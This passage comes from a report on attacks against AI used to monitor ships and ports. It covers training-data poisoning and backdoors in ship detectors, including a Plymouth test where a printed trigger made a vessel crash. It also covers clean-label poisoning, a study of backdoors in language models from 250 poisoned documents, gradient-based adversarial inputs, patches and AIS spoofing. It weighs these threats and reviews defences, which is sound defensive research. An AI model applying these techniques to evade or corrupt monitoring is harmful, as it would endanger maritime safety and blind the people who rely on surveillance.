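# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on AI-based maritime monitoring, and adversarial training as a defence

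## How AI is used to watch ships and ports, and where it can be attacked

Maritime monitoring means finding, identifying and tracking vessels at sea and in port. Coastguards, navies, port authorities and fisheries inspectors do this for purposes such as preventing collisions, catching illegal fishing boats and protecting undersea cables. Sensors now produce more data than people can look through, so these bodies use machine-learning models, which are trained on examples instead of programmed with hand-written rules, to detect vessels in images, sort them by type and flag unusual behaviour.

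Anyone who wants a vessel to go unnoticed, or to pass for something else, has a reason to make such models fail. An attacker can corrupt the examples a model learns from (data poisoning), alter the data given to a trained model (an adversarial input), or deceive the sensors, which may require no knowledge of AI.

### What each sensor measures and misses

Ships supply much of the data used to monitor them through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio system that broadcasts their identity, type, position, course and speed. According to *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, international rules require AIS on all passenger ships, on other vessels above 300 gross tonnage that sail between countries, and on cargo ships above 500 gross tonnage on domestic routes. A large ship under way reports its position every 2 to 10 seconds,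 and satellites and shore stations pick up the messages.

AIS has no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent a message or whether its contents are true. Levy and colleagues warn that an attacker with the right equipment can inject, alter or suppress messages. A ship that does not exist can therefore appear on the map. Sending false signals to a sensor or receiver is called spoofing. Reports sent in good faith can also be wrong, because the position comes from a satellite-navigation receiver, which is vulnerable to interference. *Outlook 2026*, the work programme of the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), reports that interference with navigation has become more frequent. A vessel can also transmit nothing, which the rules allow for many small craft.

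Marine radar does not depend on the vessel's cooperation. It sends out radio pulses and measures the range and bearing of whatever reflects them, and repeated measurements give a track. The track does not show the type of vessel, which matters for defending ports against hostile uncrewed boats, the subject of *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026). Cameras on shore masts or ships can provide this information, because a model can classify an approaching boat from their images at a useful distance. But the model relies on the boat's appearance, which its owner controls. Human lookouts share this weakness and have others. In a simulated closed-circuit television watch that Reifschneider cites, two-thirds of the operators missed a salient event inside their own field of attention, and experienced staff did no better than novices.

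Far from the coast, monitoring depends on satellites. Optical satellites take ordinary images that show vessels of any material and their wakes, but only by day and under a clear sky. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes, works through cloud and darkness. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* explains that SAR detects metal very well but has trouble with wood and fibreglass. The organisation, which maps fishing worldwide, added optical images for that reason and now detects about three times as many vessels.

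Neither kind of satellite provides continuous coverage. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, since updated) gives the interval between passes as 5 days for the European optical satellites Sentinel-2 and 14 days for the SAR satellite Sentinel-1, with a delay of about 5 hours before a detection reaches the user. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 90 kilometres in those 5 hours, so a detection is evidence only of the ship's earlier position.

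### Systems in service

Skylight, a free platform from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, runs detectors on images from several families of satellites. A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. Beukema and colleagues, who built the models, count 308 user organisations in more than 60 countries. Skylight reports more than 1.3 million vessel detections a month.

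Nordic Warden uses AI to assess AIS and other data, calculates the risk that each vessel poses as it enters one of 22 areas of interest, and sends a warning to ten northern European nations and NATO allies. The UK government announced its activation in January 2025, in *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, after damage to an undersea power cable in the Baltic. The system's input is largely reports and registry-like records, and a false report can distort the risk calculation however well the model works.

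Port of Antwerp-Bruges' *Comprehensive radar and camera network over the entire Antwerp port area* describes 460 cameras and 22 radars that send data to the port's traffic controllers. The cameras run software that recognises ships.

Not every automatic alert comes from a trained model. EMSA's *Facts & Figures 2025* counts 1,304 active "algorithms" that search position reports for unusual behaviour, but does not call them AI. In a 2026 interview with Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, the agency said it was still "looking into" machine learning for categorising and correlating its data. A hand-written rule has no training data to poison, but false AIS reports can defeat it just as they can defeat a model.

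### One vessel, from satellite to alert

Suppose a steel fishing boat switches off its AIS transmitter and enters a closed fishing ground on a cloudy night. Optical satellites cannot image it through the cloud, and no coastal radar reaches that far. Sentinel-1 passes overhead and records a radar image in which the hull appears as a small bright mark. The satellite sends the image to a ground station, and Skylight copies it to its own servers. Most of the five-hour delay occurs before the model starts running.

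The detector then scans the image. For Sentinel-1, Beukema and colleagues give it the new image together with older ones of the same place, so that it can discount objects that never move, such as islands and drilling platforms. A further step removes detections that coincide with known wind turbines and other structures. The output is a list of positions, each with a confidence score.

Next, the software tries to identify each detection. Suppose it has three detections and AIS reports from two ships. It calculates the distance from every detection to every reported position and chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance. This identifies two detections and leaves the fishing boat unmatched. Skylight marks unmatched vessels in red on the user's map and matched vessels in black. Since April 2025, the platform has repeated the matching every three hours because some AIS data arrive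 late, according to Skylight's *Release notes*.

An analyst, for example at a fisheries agency, sees the red mark and opens a small crop of the image centred on it. Skylight's *Introduction to Vessel Detections* tells users to judge each detection using their local knowledge, because errors occur. The decision whether to send a patrol boat comes only after this check.

### How a detector learns, and how to count its errors

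A detector contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It is trained on images that people have labelled with the correct answers. For the Sentinel-1 model, maritime experts marked 55,499 vessels by hand. The training program runs each image through the model, calculates a single number (the loss) that measures the gap between the output and the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and run the model on new images.

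Two weaknesses follow from this procedure. The model learns what a ship looks like only from the examples, so it learns errors from bad ones. An attacker can also use the calculation that guides changes to the weights, which is meant to reduce the model's error, to find changes to an image that increase it. Most adversarial inputs are based on this principle.

The confidence is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model's calculation favours a detection. It is not necessarily a true probability. Operators choose a threshold and discard every box below it. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that contain a real vessel; recall is the share of real vessels that have a box. Take an invented image with four ships, in which a detector draws five boxes:

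| Box | Confidence | What is really there | Precision if the threshold is set here | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | ship | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 2 | 0.90 | ship | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 3 | 0.70 | wave crest | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 4 | 0.60 | ship | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 5 | 0.30 | rock | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The fourth ship has no box at any threshold. A strict threshold gives no false detections but misses half the ships, while a lax one includes a rock. Average precision avoids the need to choose a threshold by summarising the whole ranking. To calculate it, researchers add up the precision each time the detector finds another real ship, count zero for any ship it never finds, and divide by the number of ships, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If there are several classes, they average the results across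 them to get mean average precision (mAP). They also have to decide how much a box must overlap the true outline to count as correct, and a stricter rule lowers the scores.

Another common measure, F1, combines precision and recall at one threshold into a single score that is high only if both are high. Beukema and colleagues report an F1 of 82.7% for Sentinel-1 and 0.81 for Sentinel-2. These results are for ordinary images, so they don't measure how the models would perform against someone trying to fool them.

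When precision and recall conflict, Skylight's developers favour precision, because their users cannot afford to burn fuel chasing a vessel that is not there. The choice is reasonable, but it means users have agreed to tolerate some missed vessels, which is what smugglers and illegal fishers would want.

### Three points of attack

The path from labelled image to alert is open to attack at three points.

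An attacker can poison the training data by adding or altering examples before training, so that the finished model fails in the way the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Developers usually keep collecting training examples after a system goes into service. Skylight's developers upgrade their models monthly, and Skylight's *Protecting Marine Life with AI* explains that users can grade each detection with a thumbs up or down, which the developers can use as a training signal. Such feedback helps a model adapt to changes at sea, such as the newly built wind turbines in the North Sea that had confused the Sentinel-1 model, but developers of any such system have to vet it as they would other training data.

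An attacker can alter an image given to a trained model, basing the changes on how the model computes its output, without interfering with its training. To alter the image digitally, the attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the sensor and the model. An adversarial patch, a printable pattern placed on or near an object, does not require this access because the camera captures the pattern as part of the image.

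An attacker who manipulates the physical scene or signal can deceive the sensor or the observer without targeting the model. For example, a ship may broadcast a false position, or a hostile boat may be disguised as a harmless one. Reifschneider cites Houthi attacks in the Red Sea in which boats carried dummies, which can make an uncrewed craft pass for a crewed fishing boat. An adversarial patch is also placed in the physical scene, but it is designed to deceive the model, whereas a disguise such as a coat of paint would also deceive a person.

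### What attackers know and what they want

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights; a grey-box attacker knows part of it; and a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals. Each study defines these terms differently. Reifschneider calls an attack grey-box if the attacker knows the detector's family and builds the attack on a model of a different size from that family, and black-box if the attacker builds it on one design and tries it on another. Both depend on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on a different one. His patches hid boats less often as the attacker's access decreased.

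White-box access to the Skylight models is realistic because they are open source and anyone can download them. Beukema and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the models for "nefarious ends" and say they have no straightforward answer to this concern. They chose openness so that researchers and conservationists could examine the models. A closed commercial product gives attackers less to work with, but it is also harder for independent researchers to test.

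An attacker may want to hide a vessel, relabel it or invent one. Hiding a vessel lowers the detector's recall, and the attacker only has to push the model's confidence below the operator's threshold. Inventing a vessel lowers precision and wastes patrols' time. Relabelling leaves the vessel on the screen under a harmless class. This can be the worst of the three for a port under threat, because a hidden vessel may still raise an alarm if radar tracks it and the camera does not detect it, whereas a supposed fishing boat that both sensors detect raises none.

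Attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, means little unless a study defines the goal and what counts as an attempt. Reifschneider counts a boat as hidden only if the detector had found it in the clean image, and in his main results he also leaves out images in which glare, blur or distance had already hidden the boat. Including these cases would overstate how often the attack works.

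### Scope, and two disputes

This report covers failures of AI used for maritime monitoring. It includes perception on uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which are steered remotely or by software, because they find other vessels with the same kinds of detector as monitoring systems. USVs are also becoming part of port surveillance. Singapore's port authority planned to expand trials of USVs with AI-enabled sensors from the second half of 2026, according to MPA's *Strengthening Maritime Competitiveness and Operational Excellence*. The report excludes general hacking of ships and shipping companies, such as the 2023 ransomware attack on DNV ShipManager, a widely used fleet-management program. That attack forced a shutdown that affected about 1,000 vessels, but it didn't cause any AI model to misidentify what was on the water.

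*Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity* (Miller, Durlik and colleagues, 2025), a review mainly of network security, lists scarce data and adversarial attacks on AI models among the field's unresolved problems. Two disputes have arisen around these problems.

The first disagreement is over which point of attack matters most. Poisoned training data could affect every system that a developer builds with it, and ordinary testing may not reveal the fault. Adversarial inputs, at least in the form of patches, require no access to the developer. The objection to prioritising either is that a false broadcast or a convincing disguise is simpler, and that real attackers already use such methods.

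The other dispute is over what to defend. One approach is to strengthen the model, chiefly by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Another is to assume that any single model or sensor will sometimes fail, and to focus on comparing independent sensors and flagging disagreement. The choice depends heavily on the answer to the first dispute. Adversarial training of an image detector does not help against a false AIS report, because the report never passes through the detector. Comparing sensors is of little use where a satellite image is the only observation of the vessel.

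## The case that corrupted training data is the main danger

The case for treating poisoning as the main danger rests mainly on timing. An attacker who disguises a boat or broadcasts a false position has to do it while someone is watching, whereas a poisoner corrupts the dataset months earlier, so the fault is already in the model's weights when the system enters service. If the fault is a backdoor, the attacker can then choose when and where to use it, and needs only to show the system the trigger.

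Ordinary testing is a poor safeguard against a backdoor because developers test a detector on images they kept out of training, and images without the trigger do not activate it. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) makes the general point that a backdoored model has low error on both the corrupted training set and unseen clean data, so neither error rate reveals the backdoor.

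Poisoning is also harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, which an update can correct, because the developer must clean the training data and then retrain the model. Training the existing model a little further on new data (fine-tuning) may not be enough. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning did not necessarily remove a backdoor.

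### One optimisation inside another

Researchers usually write poisoning as two nested problems. Let P be the training examples that the attacker adds or alters, D the examples the attacker leaves alone, θ the model's weights and L the loss. Then:

- Developer: θ(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of L(θ; x, y) over every image x and label y in D and P
- Attacker: choose P, within some limit, to maximise G(θ(P))

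G is what the attacker wants from the finished model, such as high confidence that an approaching speedboat is a ferry. For a backdoor, G has to reward both errors when the trigger is present and correct answers when it is absent. The limit may be on the number of examples or on how visibly each image may change.

The attacker never edits the model's parameters directly; the developer's own training does the damage while working as intended. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, 100 carry a trigger and a false label. A model that ignores the trigger is marked wrong on those 100 images, which raises its loss. If it learns the trigger as an extra rule, it can match all 10,000 labels, so training favours learning that rule.

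To solve this problem exactly, the attacker would have to train a new detector for every candidate P, which is far too slow. Practical attacks use shortcuts that often assume some knowledge of the model the developer will train.

### Wrong labels, triggers and clean labels

Label corruption is the simplest kind of poisoning. The attacker changes the labels but not the images, for instance by marking a cargo ship as a buoy or deleting its bounding box. Large-scale corruption is easy to notice because the model's test results for the affected class collapse. Walter and colleagues make this point, and *AutoDetect* (2025), which concerns poisoned object detectors in military use, likewise argues that extensive testing would expose a detector that fails on an entire class. Both arguments assume that the test labels are correct, but an attacker who can also change the test set can make a bad model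 look good. A few wrong labels are harder to find because they look like ordinary human mistakes. In a satellite radar image, a second expert may not be able to say which label is right.

In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and changes their labels. Anyone who opened one of those images could see both the pattern and the false label, but they would first have to find it among tens of thousands of images.

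Clean-label poisoning passes even that inspection, because a reviewer sees a boat labelled "boat". A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and uses them to classify the image. The attacker alters the boat image so that its features resemble those of a different image, the target, but the changes are too slight for a person to notice. Training then leads the model to associate those features with the label "boat", so it classifies the target as a boat when it appears.

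An attacker can corrupt a model with very few poisoned images. Shafahi et al. (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, controlled an image classifier's behaviour with a single poisoned image when the developer reused a pretrained model, and with about 50 when the developer trained the whole model. Their classifiers sorted small pictures with one subject each. A detector also has to find the object and draw a box around it, which is why *AutoDetect* doubts that attacks on classifiers carry over directly to detectors.

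The method can also target sensors other than cameras. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) describe a clean-label backdoor for detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their attack needs no inside knowledge of the model and only a small number of poisoned samples, but they did not test it at sea.

### The Plymouth test

The most concrete maritime evidence comes from the University of Plymouth, where Walter and colleagues attacked the software of Bauza, an experimental USV that the university operates and shares with the Royal Navy. A remote operator normally controls Bauza. If the satellite link fails, a program takes over and runs a detector on images from the forward camera, using a model from YOLO, a widely used family of fast open-source models. The vessel continues its mission if the detector finds nothing, but stops and waits for the link to return if it finds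 any object.

Letting a poisoned model steer a large, heavy boat in a busy port would have been dangerous, so the team ran the riskier tests with the same software on a much smaller USV, Yellow Tin, and controlled the throttle manually.

The researchers added a coloured pattern to some images in the stored data and changed their labels. After training, the model detected ordinary vessels correctly. The researchers displayed a printed copy of the pattern on a real vessel. As soon as the pattern came into view, sometimes from a considerable distance, the model assigned the vessel to a class that did not count as a detection, and the USV ran into it. This result depended on the choice of class, because Bauza's program responds in the same way to every object. If the model had classified the vessel as a buoy, the USV would still have stopped.

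The sun's position was a key variable in the attack, and the model responded to the pattern more consistently when the light was behind the USV. Larger patterns worked at longer range. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and ordinary detection, so an operator cannot rely on bad conditions for protection.

Walter and colleagues give no success rate or number of runs, and they leave measuring the separate effects of light, size and sea state to later work. The test therefore shows that a printed trigger can work outside the laboratory and cause a collision, but not how reliably it does so. Bauza's program was also an easy target, a prototype with no defences against attacks on its model and no second type of sensor to check the camera against. The attackers could also alter the training, validation and test data together, which is nearly the most access a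 poisoner could have.

### Two clean-label studies of ship detectors

Two published studies apply clean-label poisoning to ship detectors. In *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, Lee and Lee (2023) imagined pirates publishing a poisoned dataset that a developer of collision-avoidance software then uses. They made the poisoned images with Shafahi et al.'s method and trained a YOLO detector on clean and poisoned images together. The attack was meant to make the detector mistake a boat for a ferry.

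The model performed well in ordinary tests, with a mean average precision of 0.858. Lee and Lee then ran it on two video clips. It misclassified all 168 frames of the first clip and none of the 528 frames of the second, though it missed two. They had presumably made the poison for the scene in the first clip.

The result of 168 out of 168 is closer to one success than to 168, because successive frames of a video are nearly identical. If the clips differ in the way that seems likely, the poison worked only on the scene it was made for. That is a practical weakness, because a pirate would have to predict, long before the attack, roughly what the victim's camera would see. Lee and Lee say that they worked under limited conditions.

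Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, report poisoning the same family of detector, using the same collection of harbour videos from Singapore. They write that this reduced the model's accuracy on rafts from 88.6% to 64.3%, mostly because the model misclassified rafts as boats, and barely affected its accuracy on kayaks and ferries. This would be a more worrying result than Lee and Lee's because it concerns a whole class of object rather than one scene.

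The paper by Ingle and colleagues offers only weak support for the claim that corrupted training data is the main danger. "Raft" is absent from its list of classes in the dataset, and the share of rafts that the model mistook for boats is 36.1% in one passage and 20.7% in another. The paper does not state how many poisoned images were used, so readers cannot tell how much poisoning produced the effect. Much of the rest of the paper measures a different attack, in which the input images given to a trained model are altered. Two tables give different accuracies for one standard method at the same attack strength, 61.2% and 52.6%.

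The detector's scores on clean images also nearly match those of Lee and Lee, whom the paper does not cite. Mean average precision is 0.857 against 0.858, and average precision for boats is 0.937 in both. Both studies used the same dataset and detector, which may explain part of the similarity. Still, the paper adds little to the evidence, and Lee and Lee's narrower experiment is still the better guide to what clean-label poisoning can do to a ship detector.

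### False broadcasts in stored AIS data

Many monitoring models are trained on stored AIS reports rather than images. They learn what normal traffic looks like and flag ships that depart from it. The archived reports come from the same unauthenticated broadcasts that controllers watch live, and receivers store false positions in the same form as true ones. Unless someone removes a false position, it becomes a training example for anyone who later trains a model on the archive.

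Suppose a model flags any route that fewer than 1 in 1,000 archived voyages have followed. Making a route look ordinary would take five false voyages in quiet waters with 5,000 archived voyages, but 500 in a busy strait with 500,000. The areas with the least traffic, where an unusual voyage ought to stand out, would therefore be the easiest to contaminate.

False reports can also corrupt the labels of other data. Some developers label ships in satellite images by matching them to AIS reports, because this costs much less than paying experts. If a ship broadcasts the wrong type, its image gets the wrong label, even though no one has broken into a computer system. Skylight's hand-marked Sentinel-1 images avoid this problem.

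Training data can be corrupted without anyone intending to attack an AI system. A smuggler who fakes a position to deceive today's controllers may also contaminate the archive by accident. An honest ship whose satellite navigation suffers interference may do the same. Developers can discard reports that imply impossible speeds, but they need another source of data to recognise a false track that resembles a real ship's.

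It is well established that receivers accept false AIS reports. The experiments by Walter and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Ingle and colleagues all concern camera images, so they are not evidence that an attacker could use such reports to corrupt a track model. Deliberate poisoning through an AIS archive is plausible on present evidence, but it is not known how many false reports it would take or whether the resulting errors would be useful to the attacker.

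### How much poison is enough

Older estimates are mostly percentages. Walter and colleagues cite one study that put the share of training data an attacker must poison below 0.1%, and another in which accuracy fell by 11% for every 3% of the data poisoned. The gap is smaller than it looks because the attacks had different aims, and making a model worse in general takes far more poisoned data than teaching it one specific error.

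Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that the percentage of poisoned data is the wrong measure. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

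The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but this did not weaken their effect. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight adjustments on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, however much clean data comes in between.

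If this held for ship detectors, larger datasets would not protect them from poisoning, and collecting more data would give attackers more places to insert the same fixed number of poisoned samples. There are several reasons to be cautious about assuming that it does.

Ship datasets are small. Of the 55,499 vessels marked for Skylight's Sentinel-1 model, 250 poisoned examples would be about 0.45%, a share thousands of times larger than in the biggest language model tested. The language-model result surprised people because poisoning worked even when the bad examples were extremely diluted. They would hardly be diluted in a ship dataset, so the result matters less there, and 250 bad examples would be easier to find.

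Experiments on models that process images do not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage of the training data matters. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the success of a backdoor in an object detector rose with the percentage of poisoned data and levelled off above 0.9%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, image triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor in another model of this type failed completely at 0.1%. Because these comparisons vary the percentage but not the size of the dataset, the number of poisoned examples rises with the percentage, and either could explain the results.

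A more serious difficulty is that poisoned data alone does not reliably implant backdoors in object detectors, as *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found when it re-examined earlier attacks. One attack, meant to make a detector assign objects to a false class, appeared to succeed more than 99% of the time on three kinds of detector. But a detector can draw two boxes around the same object, and in 45% to 76% of cases, depending on the detector, it also reported the true class. In those cases, a port controller would see a hostile boat labelled with both the false class and the correct one.

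Attacks meant to make objects disappear varied even more in their success. One succeeded about 98% of the time on one detector and only 29% on another. On a third, it succeeded 44% of the time but roughly halved the model's ordinary accuracy, which any test would reveal. Attacks still sometimes failed with substantially more poisoned data. Dunnett and colleagues achieved consistent success rates of around 97% or more only by assuming that the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

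A trigger is also harder to deliver reliably to a ship's camera than to a language model, which receives a typed phrase exactly as the attacker wrote it. Glare, spray and distance can distort a printed pattern, and Dunnett and colleagues note earlier findings that backdoors trained with digitally added triggers work less well with physical ones. The Plymouth test shows that physical triggers can still work.

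Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not establish whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor they tested this way, which casts some doubt on the claim that poisoning is permanent. The earlier experiments that Walter and colleagues cite show that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor, but they do not show that it always fails.

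### What the defences would have caught

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It recommends, among other measures, that developers track where their data comes from, verify its integrity with cryptographic hashes, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel in an image produces a different code. If a developer records the hashes when the data arrives and checks them before training, the developer can detect any tampering in between.

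Checking the files against a list of hashes would probably have stopped the Plymouth attack, in which the researchers altered data that the developers had already stored, unless the attackers could also replace the list. Walter and colleagues recommend hashing, secure storage and logs of who has opened the data, and they criticise the lack of logging they found. But a matching hash only proves that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. In Lee and Lee's scenario, attackers poison the images before the developer downloads them, so the images would pass every check.

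Provenance records, which list who collected and labelled each item and when, help in that second situation, though mostly after the event. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can remove everything that came from it and retrain. The records are less useful for AIS data, because they may show which receiver picked up a message but cannot show that the ship was at the reported position.

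The remaining option is to detect the poisoned images directly. Walter and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, and it achieved a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71 on poisoned images it had not seen before. At those rates, a filter would find 71 of every 100 poisoned images and leave 29 in the dataset. It would also send about 10 clean images to the reviewer.

That precision is unlikely to hold in practice, because it depends on how rare poisoned images are. If we assume the test contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, the filter wrongly flagged about 10 of every 100 clean ones. In a dataset of 9,900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, it would wrongly flag about 990 clean images, and only about one flag in 15 would be correct. A patient team could still check every flagged image, and Walter and colleagues fairly present the filter as a way to select images for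 closer inspection.

Whether the 29 missed images matter depends on the attack. Shafahi et al. needed only one image under favourable conditions. But a text filter with the same recall would reduce 250 poisoned documents to about 73, and 100 were too few for the attack to work in experiments by Souly et al.

Defences against poisoning may improve. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning training data by its similarity to already verified examples, which needs a trustworthy set to start from. Dunnett and colleagues found only one method designed to remove backdoors from object detectors, and it does not extend to all the common designs. Adversarial training is not an obvious substitute, because it is aimed at altered inputs.

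### Does the attacker have access?

The main objection to ranking poisoning first is that the attacker needs access to the training data. The developers of Bauza's detector collected their own images and did not send them to outside labellers, which Walter and colleagues count as reducing the risk. A navy that trains on its own classified recordings is at even lower risk. Someone who has broken into a developer's computers could also sabotage the system in simpler ways, although few of them would stay hidden for as long.

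The reply is that few developers make everything themselves. Part of Bauza's training data came from the web, which an attacker can reach without breaking into the developer's systems. As Shafahi et al. observe, a clean-label poisoner can put images online and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up. Labelled ship images are scarce, so research groups share them, as the two clean-label studies did with the Singapore videos. A fault in a popular dataset could therefore spread to many models. An attacker could also introduce bad data through user feedback of the kind Skylight collects.

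Pretrained models give attackers another opening. Bauza's detector, like many others, began as a general model that someone else had trained. Whoever trains such a model controls the whole training process, and Dunnett and colleagues could implant backdoors reliably when they had that control. They consider this scenario realistic because companies often outsource training or build on weights from outside sources. Hashing the ship images would not help, because the backdoor would already be in the weights. A developer worried about backdoors should therefore examine the origin of the starting model at least as closely as the images.

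An attacker could plausibly reach the training data through public sources, but not easily. The attacker has to hope that the right developer picks up the material, that enough of it survives cleaning, and that the model still misbehaves when the attacker needs it to. Walter and colleagues called the backdoor one of their most effective attacks on the vessel's AI. But they ranked the adversarial patch among the attacks most likely to be tried, because it can have the same effect without access to the training data.

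## The case that manipulated images are the main danger

An attacker who manipulates images needs only to change what the sensor records, and does not have to alter the developer's data. A developer can photograph every training example in person, hash every file and check where the starting model came from, and the finished detector will still be vulnerable, because the weakness arises from ordinary training on unaltered images.

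Unlike a poisoner, an attacker who manipulates inputs can also wait until the system is in service, practise on a similar model, and try a new pattern if the first one fails. The developer has no corrupted file to find and delete.

Such attacks have worked on roads. Reifschneider cites experiments in which stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to label it as a speed limit sign, and patches on the road surface caused a production lane-centring system to steer out of its lane. These experiments don't establish whether a pattern on a moving hull can cause similar errors in a port's camera system, which depends partly on why such attacks work.

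### Why small changes add up

The simplest model with this weakness multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a confidence:

- score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
- confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, and the score for "ship" is 1, which gives a confidence of 73%.

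Suppose the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person would not notice. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, so every change lowers the score. The total drop is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, which takes the score from 1 to −1 and the confidence from 73% to 27%.

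Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half of the changes raise it and half lower it. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.02, the typical shift from noise is only 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's, and the confidence stays at about 73%. A detector that copes well with a grainy camera can therefore still fail when an attacker makes changes no larger than the grain.

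The success of these attacks depends largely on how many pixels they change. Walter and colleagues, the Plymouth team that attacked the uncrewed boat Bauza, also tried changing very few pixels. Earlier research had fooled classifiers of small, low-resolution images by altering a single pixel. This worked less well on the sharper images from Bauza's camera, and altering 50 pixels had only limited success.

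### Following the gradient

For small enough changes to an image, a real detector behaves much like a weighted sum. The gradient supplies the weights in that sum. It has one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training software already computes gradients to adjust the model's own weights, and it can continue the same calculation back to the pixels.

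The fast gradient sign method uses this list once:

- x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In this formula x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient. The sign function keeps only each number's plus or minus sign, so every pixel changes by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For the linear model above, this is the attack that moved the score by 2.

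The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

- xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Π pulls it back to that limit. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), a paper on defending radar classifiers, describes the goal as maximising the loss within that limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead changes the pixels to reduce the loss for that false label.

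Taking more steps usually helps, but the gain can be small. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) tried both methods on eight models that classify SAR images of land vehicles, with full access to each model. The single step succeeded 69.75% of the time on average and the repeated version 72.95%, though the repeated version did slightly worse on three of the eight models. None of the models had to find ships at sea.

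Both methods need the model's gradient, which only a white-box attacker has. Other attackers can compute the changes on a substitute model and rely on them to fool the target model too. If they can read the target model's confidence, they can also search by trial and error. Walter and colleagues did this with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many random variations of an image, keeps the most effective, and varies those again. In their example, Bauza's detector initially detected a boat with a confidence of 0.82. The attack lowered this below the threshold of 0.3, so the detector no longer reported the boat.

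Getting the altered pixels to the detector is difficult. Walter and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to change Bauza's camera feed in real time, at up to 60 images a second, and that anyone with this access could probably take control of the boat by simpler means. An attacker would have more time with satellite images, since hours pass before a detection reaches the user, but would still have to break into a ground station or a server. For cameras, then, the claim that image manipulation is the main danger depends on patches.

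### What a patch has to survive

An invisible attack changes every pixel slightly. A patch changes a small area as much as the attacker likes, and anyone who looks at the boat can see it. The attacker also has to design it before knowing exactly what the camera will record, so the pattern has to work on average:

- choose P to minimise the average of C(A(P, x, t)) over many images x and viewing conditions t

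P is the patch, A produces the image with the patch in place under the given conditions, and C is the detector's highest confidence for the vessel. This averaging over conditions is called expectation over transformation.

Printing limits a patch's colours, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. When a boat is so far away that it fills only a few dozen pixels, fine detail blurs and only broad shapes remain. Sun, cloud and rain alter brightness and contrast, spray covers parts of the hull, and the boat rolls and turns. Each of these constraints narrows the choice of patterns, so a patch that works tolerably in all conditions will usually be weaker in any one of them than a patch made for that condition.

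Navies have an obvious interest in such patterns. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) lists research on adversarial camouflage for naval vessels that goes back to 2019.

### Ships seen from above

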